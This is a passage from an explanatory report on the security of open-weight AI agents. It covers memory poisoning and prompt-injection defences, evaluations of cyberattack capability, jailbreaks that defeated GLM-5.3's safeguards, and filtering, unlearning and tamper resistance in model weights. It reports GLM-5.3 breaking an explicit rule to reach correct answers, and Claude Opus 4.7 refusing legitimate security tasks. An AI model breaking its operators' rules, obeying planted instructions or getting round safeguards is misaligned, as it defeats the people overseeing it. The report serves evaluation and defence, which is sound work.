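Hijacking tests count how often an agent obeys a planted instruction, so they reveal little about ordinary errors in the data. In the earlier example, a fifth of the bank details in the firm's supplier register are out of date. If an agent paid 300 invoices a month from that register, spread evenly among suppliers, it would send about 60 payments a month to old accounts, even if it followed its instructions exactly and no attacker could hijack it.

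The agent might detect the problem if the invoice shows a different account, but it then has to choose which record to use. Using the invoice would correct outdated entries, but it would also let a thief redirect payments with a false invoice. The register would prevent that theft but keep the old errors. The safest rule is to ask a person whenever the two disagree, which in this example means about 60 questions a month until someone cleans up the register.

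A memory system may hide such a conflict before the agent sees it. Das and colleagues explain that Mem0 compares each new fact with the facts it already holds, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. This keeps the notes short. But a wrong new fact may replace a correct one, and the agent would have no sign that the two ever conflicted.

False values are difficult in another way because they can appear in a document that contains no suspicious instruction to ignore, as when a bad scan turns 1,000 into 7,000. Reflection's standard guidance for its agents allows them to take values for the user's task from tool results, but not new instructions. This is a sensible defence against hijacking, but it would let the 7,000 through. Comparing the figure with the purchase order would be more likely to catch the error.

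Information that suits one task can also be wrong for the next. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent built a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later reused the tool on medical records without checking whether its list of details to remove suited the new data. The tool worked as intended, but it left in ages and postcodes, which could help someone identify the patients.

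All these errors affect open and closed models alike. The *MemPoison* results suggest that agents often rely on what their memory contains, but attackers design planted memories to be persuasive, so those rates may overstate the effect of an accidental error. A firm can measure its own risk more directly by adding known errors to a copy of its records and counting how many the agent catches.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

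The cheapest defence against hijacking is a paragraph of instructions. Reflection added one to its harness, telling the agent to treat tool results as data and to ignore any commands in them. In one of its two sets of tasks, this had the following effect:

| Open-weight model | Hijacked without the paragraph | Hijacked with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
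| Inkling 1T | 45.4% | 4.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.6% | 11.6% | −3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer | 17.0% | 0.5% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.0% | 0.7% | −5.0 |
| Beam | 3.6% | 0.0% | +1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.2% | 0.0% | −3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −5.0 |

There were only 60 ordinary tasks, so a 5-point change is three tasks and could be chance. The benefit is much larger for the weaker models. But the attack used the same message every time, and an attacker who knew about the paragraph could try to word the message to get past it.

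The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a separate test in which the security company Gray Swan let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual hijacking attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the attacker eventually found one that worked. Gray Swan used different harnesses, so the test doesn't show how much Reflection's paragraph would have helped.

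Instructions also reduce the harm from misleading memories, but less reliably. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, the share of harmful choices in the feedback cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. Asking agents to check outside software for safety before using it worked better, raising Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%.

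Stronger protection comes from software that limits what the agent can store or do. Das and colleagues tested four such defences and measured how well the assistant still performed seven kinds of ordinary task. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores and searches pieces of past conversations:

| Defence | Attack success after 100 sessions | Average success on ordinary tasks | Does any kind of task fail completely? |
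|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | No |
| Store only what the user writes | 5% | 89% | No |
| Store nothing from sessions that read untrusted material | 5% | 71% | Yes |
| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No |
| Block sending after the agent reads untrusted material or memories derived from it | 0% | 71% | Yes |

Storing only the user's words appears to cause little loss on average, but it cut the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions from 95% to 25%. The effect of the length limit depends heavily on the type of memory. With a simple list of notes, the limit left the success rate of attacks on Gemini unchanged at 85%.

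Blocking sends is the only one of the four that Das and colleagues could prove secure, provided that the software correctly tracks everything derived from untrusted material. It doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, so it should protect a weak open-weight model as well as a strong closed one. But the invoice agent's job is to read messages from outsiders and then send payments. If the firm applied the same rule to payments, a person would have to approve every payment that followed from an email.

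The firm could instead let the agent pay known accounts automatically and stop it from storing anything it reads in emails. A planted invoice could no longer change how the agent treats later ones. But the agent would also fail to record a supplier's genuine change of bank, so it would keep paying the old account until someone updated the register.

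## Tests of what open-weight agents can do when misused

The invoice firm uses its agent for honest work, so the danger comes from what the agent reads. A criminal can download the same model and tell it to attack someone, and the agent is then dangerous because it follows its user's instructions. Evaluators measure this danger by giving agents an attacker's tasks in a test environment where they can't harm anyone and recording how far they get.

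Most published tests concern cyberattacks, partly because a computer can check the result, such as whether an agent has taken over a simulated network. Biological misuse is harder to test because nobody can safely let a model's user complete the harmful task.

### How evaluators measure dangerous ability

Some cyber tests consist of short tasks that each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner didn't intend). Others put the agent on a cyber range, a simulated network where it must carry out an entire attack, with each step depending on earlier ones.

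Some of the results below use ExploitBench, a set of 41 short tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task is about a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent submits code, and the benchmark runs it and scores it by what it manages to do. An agent gets the full 16 points for arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code they choose.

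A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the evaluator's work of drawing out the model's abilities. Elicitation includes the choice of harness and instructions, the number of attempts, the tokens allowed for each attempt and any further training. The provider of a closed model controls several of these for its customers, so it is reasonable to test the service as customers receive it. Users of an open-weight model control all of them, and can rewrite the harness, remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and leave it running for weeks. An open-weight model that fails a test in its default setup may therefore still succeed when a skilled user improves the setup.

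When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). According to the logs, in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 never called the tool that scores submitted code. The institute then changed three harness settings that controlled how the model's reasoning was switched on and passed back to it. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, though the institute couldn't tell how much each setting had contributed. From the first run alone, the newer model would have seemed the less dangerous of the two.

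Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that solves a task one time in five has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three tries (1 − 0.8³). CAISI kept the best of three tries on each task and gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, while the Japanese institute allowed one try. Best-of-three scoring is closer to the situation of an attacker who can practise in private and use only the exploit that works.

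### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the first study designed around this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Its researchers tested the model as the public would receive it, and also tested copies they had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For hacking, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

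Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The retrained gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what people could do with open models, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

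The conclusion depended on the models available in mid-2025 and is now out of date. CAISI later found gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking still fairly close on two cyber benchmarks, with Kimi ahead on one (50.5 to 42.2) and gpt-oss ahead on the other (49.5 to 40.0). But by autumn 2026, open-weight models were writing complete exploits and taking over simulated company networks. OpenAI's finding that a retrained gpt-oss stayed below o3 gives no reassurance about these newer models.

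The method is still useful, but several later evaluations did not use it. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 as Z.ai had released it, and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro without modifying it. Someone who trained those models further for hacking might make them more capable than they were in these tests.

### The gap in July 2026

AISI made the July estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in cyber capability. It had earlier estimated the gap at six to ten months, based on internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

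The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI also found the two models about equal in its own cyber tests. AISI's other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

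AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the average ExploitBench score for those models.

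| | ExploitBench score | Average progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | Step 17 of 32 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 76% | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

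Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can try again, although on a real network the failed runs might alert the owner.

The evaluators had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so such a criminal might find this open model more useful even though it is weaker.

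### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, using cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company reported that the model scored 84.5%, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

In an outside assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

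Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and made available only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, which AsiaOne reports as 12% and 14%. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly half the time, so these numbers do not show that Mythos Preview was better.

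Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

The results of the Japanese institute's corrected test, published on 30 October, are consistent with the September results. GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest tier on eight of the 41 tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of those eight. GLM-5.2 never reached that tier, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached it once. The institute reran only the two GLM models with the new settings and kept Opus 4.8's earlier score of 5.22 points, so comparing GLM-5.3 with Opus 4.8 is less even than comparing the two GLM models. Running GLM-5.3 once through all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or $16.57 per task.

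Irregular's October test required longer attacks, in 13 scenarios based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The agent had to choose a route into a network, coordinate steps across several machines and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios differed, so the scores can't be compared precisely.

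Irregular also found that some high scores may partly reflect code that models remember from training. In a separate test, the company planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model used remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original version of a file can notice what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. In some runs, the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate scores for both open-weight and closed models without changing the gap between them much.

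The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. This matters for honest deployers too, because an agent that breaks a rule to get the right answer might also exceed its permissions in order to finish an invoice.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most recent result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. AISI used three new ranges with stronger protection than its older ones, including real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

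| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy | Not completed | Not completed |

The result shows that a model anyone can download now performs at about the level of a closed model that Anthropic released in June under restricted access. Kimi's one extra success in ten is too small a difference to show that it is the better attacker. In July, Kimi K3 had completed an easier range once in ten runs.

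AISI found that successful runs cost about $42 each, not counting failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, three successes in ten attempts on Doing Life would mean about $140 per completed attack, which is still very little compared with the cost of days of an expert's time.

AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" while open models have become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed Zero Energy, so closed models have improved too. But a constant gap doesn't make a company's network any easier to defend if both kinds of model keep improving, because the company has to withstand the attacks that people can actually carry out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

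### Why estimates of the lag differ

The estimates range from about four to seven months, even for the same model:

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
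| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months |

The Epoch AI estimate is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The general capability lag starts from the December 2025 release of GPT-5.2, which CAISI found comparable to GLM-5.2 overall. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro runs from Mythos 5's release in June to Kimi's in October. It is about five months if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights for download.

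Part of the variation comes from what each test measures. A model can write exploits well and still do poorly on a 32-step attack, as GLM-5.2's results suggest. Combining several benchmarks into one index evens out such differences, but the choice of benchmarks then affects the result. On CAISI's overall cyber scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%. CAISI placed most models on this scale using several benchmarks, but it had only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so K3's position is less certain.

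A lag in months can also be small when the difference in scores is large. Suppose the best closed model scores 30 in January, 35 in February, 40 in March and 75 in April, and nothing better appears before July. An open model released in July with a score of 40 is 35 points behind but only four months behind, because it matches the March model. If the open model scores 34 on another test, its lag grows to between five and six months, although its score is only six points lower. Similarly, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This helps explain how Kimi K3 could be far below the leading US models in July while open models in general lagged by only months.

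The Decoder suggests another reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of exploits. The resulting model could then match Claude on general benchmarks but not in hacking. Nobody has confirmed this hypothesis about K3. Even if it is correct, the filters may only delay other developers, because Z.ai could improve its model, GLM-5.3, by having it practise.

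### How often the models refused

A model's abilities matter less to a criminal if it won't use them on request. The open-weight models in these tests rarely refused.

| Model | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Refused no cyberattack or biology tasks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Occasionally refused short tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Refused no tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of attempts to bypass them |
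| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Refused no tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | SaferAI | Refused too often to complete the cyber test |

The results from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The models may still refuse other harmful requests. The House report put the ordinary refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model at roughly 95%, whereas Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3. The difference may arise because refusal tests usually contain openly harmful requests, while a cyber task can look like a security team testing its own network. Refusing all such tasks would also deny help to the defenders who are supposed to benefit from open release, and Claude Opus 4.7's refusals have this drawback.

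Anthropic reports that the methods that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and could prepare it for known methods, so this doesn't show that Claude resists attacks Anthropic has not seen. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of methods for getting past the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each method worked on a wide range of requests.

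### Biology

The public evidence on biology is much thinner. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as cyber tasks. The Next Web's account of the tests gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the models were or how hard the tasks were.

This result weakens any reassurance from OpenAI's 2025 study, in which gpt-oss scored below o3 even after being trained for biology. Without such training, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models much newer than o3. But the size of that lag doesn't show how much practical help any of these models would give a novice.

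The cyber results can't show how much a model would help with a biological attack, and AISI warns against using them to judge other abilities. An exploit is text, so a model can write it, run it, read the error message and try again within minutes. In biology, someone has to do the laboratory work, and a test that scores a model's answers can't show whether that person would succeed. Better evidence would come from experiments in which people attempt harmless laboratory procedures, some with a model's help and others with only the internet.

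### From test networks to real ones

The cyber ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company would be. The Last Ones has no defensive software or staff watching for intruders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route to the goal. AISI's newer ranges add basic protection but still lack active defenders and cloud services.

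ExploitBench has a similar limitation. It runs V8 on its own, but a real browser adds further protection, including a sandbox that limits the damage an exploit can do, so an exploit that earns all 16 points would not by itself take over someone's computer. The flaws are also already known. A model may have had descriptions of them in its training data, and a high score doesn't show that it could find new ones.

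Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. AISI believes its July setup slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The ranges also require the agent to work alone, whereas a human hacker could help it past the step where it stalls. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average without help.

How much the lack of defenders in these tests matters depends on the target. A bank has people watching its network at night, but a firm with twenty employees usually doesn't, and its computers may be years behind on security updates. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. Many firms like the one with the invoice agent have such networks.

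None of these tests measures how many people would try, so evidence about real attacks has to come from incident reports.

Several of the evaluators also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its findings support its public argument for testing models before release. Z.ai gains customers when its model looks capable, and OpenAI was judging its own product. CAISI belongs to the US government, which treats Chinese AI as a strategic rival. Yet on ExploitBench, the only test for which several evaluators published comparable figures for GLM-5.3, the results are fairly close. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points, the Japanese institute 8.34 and CAISI 9.8. CAISI's figure may be the highest because CAISI allowed three tries.

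## Tests of safeguards built into the weights

The open-weight models in the cyber tests rarely refused an attacker's task. Even if they had refused more often, anyone with the weights could have tried to train the refusals away. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that still work after a user modifies the model. So far, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than training the model not to use it, but only for some kinds of knowledge.

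### What travels with a download

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the controls a provider places around a closed model cannot restrict people who download a model and run it themselves, and that these people can also leave out any filter that is separate from the model.

Anyone running an open-weight agent can leave out any part of it except the weights. The usual safeguard in the weights is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declined requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes the argument that this training puts a suppressive "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. That would help explain why even ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

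Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text so that the model never learns it. Or they can modify the trained model, either by trying to make it forget the material (unlearning) or by training it so that later tampering has less effect (tamper-resistant training).

### Filtering out biological knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They wanted the filtered models to know little that would help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid working with dangerous material, they used expert but harmless knowledge of viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in. A public test called WMDP-Bio measures this knowledge.

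The screening had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the stand-in subjects. A simple program then searched the training text for these terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of them to need a closer look.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the ones that the first stage had flagged. It estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the program removed those above a threshold. This stage can spare a school biology text that happens to mention pathogens.

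The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. This share should be smaller for larger models, because the computation for screening depends on the amount of text, while the computation for training also depends on model size. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08%.

O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier for only part of one model's data. In the main stage of training, which covered 500 billion tokens, they dropped every document that the term list flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version of the filter again dropped every flagged document (9.36%), while the other used the classifier and dropped 4.96%. They preferred losing harmless documents to missing harmful ones.

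The filtered models did no better than chance on tests of the unwanted knowledge when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They showed no loss on 53 subjects outside biology, on ordinary school and college biology, or on tests of common sense and reading. However, the models were weaker than others of their size and had no training as chat assistants. A more capable model might lose something that these tests would not reveal.

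O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once based on a batch of examples. The best existing safeguards added after pre-training had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

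This is a large improvement but a modest barrier. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could continue for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, and nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

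### When the missing information is in the context

A model trained on filtered data can still use information in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. When given the abstracts, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model.

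An agent with a search tool can find such a text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the agent's user could have run the same search, so the model may not add much help. But finding the right paper takes skill. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than non-experts and suggest that the same may be true of models, in which case a filtered agent would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

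O'Brien and colleagues had more success against supplied information with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering also improved protection against several other attacks. But none of the safeguards, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

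The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the last stage of training, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This added no convincing protection, and later fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Where filtering has done less

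Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that success may depend on details of the filter. This is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used for screening.

Casper and colleagues also conclude from several studies that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data can give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency, such as toxic language, does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxic language differs because a model doesn't need rare facts to produce insults, whereas explaining a laboratory procedure takes precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text. Some models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were even easier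 to prompt into producing it, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

In a more recent case, Moonshot found that its Kimi K3.1 Pro model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept general coding tasks.

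Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Its private test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
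| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3. An attacker might also make up the difference with more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt were independent, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89%. In practice, the model may fail some tasks no matter how many attempts it makes.

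The benefit is even smaller when judged by marginal risk because, according to Moonshot's own figures, someone who wanted the missing ability could download DeepSeek's model instead. The cuts would matter more if DeepSeek and other developers made them too.

Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AISI's December tests are compatible with that aim, since OpenAI's Astra models had already completed a simulated network that K3.1 Pro could not. However, Moonshot did not promise to make the model harmless, and a model behind the frontier can still be good enough to break into a small firm.

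Publishing scores with and without the cuts is rare and useful, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. The scores also don't show whether the effect of the cuts would survive retraining, because Moonshot compared its two models as originally trained and AISI tested the released model unmodified. There is reason to doubt that it would, since the biology models had almost no knowledge of the subject when their retraining began, whereas K3.1 Pro already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

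### Knowledge that attackers and defenders share

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biological weapons because most of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge. For example, a training document might explain that a program copies a customer's name into memory without checking its length. That explanation could help a programmer fix the program or an attacker break into it. Removing every such explanation would make the model worse at writing safe software, but keeping them would teach it to recognise weaknesses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question for filtering.

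Filtering text also does little to limit what a model learns through practice, such as the cyber tasks on which Z.ai trained GLM-5.3. This is presumably why Moonshot had to remove practice tasks as well as documents. Written knowledge matters more in biology, where a model can't practise laboratory work in the same way.

A more precise filter may help with subjects that overlap. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. A biography of a doctor, for example, could keep its account of her childhood and lose only a sentence about treatment. The training program excluded the filtered tokens from the calculation that adjusts the weights, and in one version of the method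 it also hid them from the model.

Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, while harming ability in biology less. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the tokens made it about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computation. The models filtered by token scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

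Rathi and Radford also found that both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Their filtered models were ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a model does not always need to know a subject to recognise and refuse it. Classifier mistakes weakened the effect, but the researchers could compensate by marking more tokens, though this also removed some harmless knowledge.

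These results are encouraging for laboratory science, but it is unclear how far they apply to hacking. GLM-5.3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Medicine also has its own vocabulary, which helps a classifier separate it from the rest of biology. In the example of the customer's name, the attacker and the programmer need the same sentence, so even a finer filter could not remove it for one and keep it for the other.

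### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. Unlearning starts from a finished model, which the developer trains to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its other abilities. But the knowledge may remain in the weights even if the model has learned not to show it, and a little further training can then bring it back.

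Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent that recovery. The developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning on the model, measures how much of the unwanted behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would restore less of it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known version, TAR, presented it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its tests, and concluded that progress on the problem was possible.

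Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. But when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many failed within dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with an added defence, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing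 one).

Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 with no added defence and 0.76 with TAR, but the TAR-defended model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

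Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful:

| Defence and model | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, with defence | Strong attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| A version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

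The defences failed against the strong attack, which is the one a determined criminal would use. But the weak attack resembles what could happen to the invoice firm if its old emails included a few bad examples. A defence that works only against weak attacks could still protect honest users from spoiling their own models, as long as it didn't reduce the models' abilities too much.

Newer proposals have a harder goal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from later learning a chosen ability, even from clean data the developer has never seen, while keeping it otherwise useful. Such a method would have to pass the same kind of outside tests that earlier defences failed.

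### Why testers disagree about durability

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring in training steps. One step can cover a few short examples or hundreds of long ones, so 500 steps in one study may involve more text than 5,000 in another. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty because, as Casper and colleagues point out, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

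Results also depend on how hard the testers try. The same attack can fail with one setting and succeed with another, so a defence tested with only one or two settings may have held by chance. Teams that propose a defence also tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. A finite set of attacks can establish only the minimum harm that a skilled person could achieve, so it cannot prove that a model is safe.

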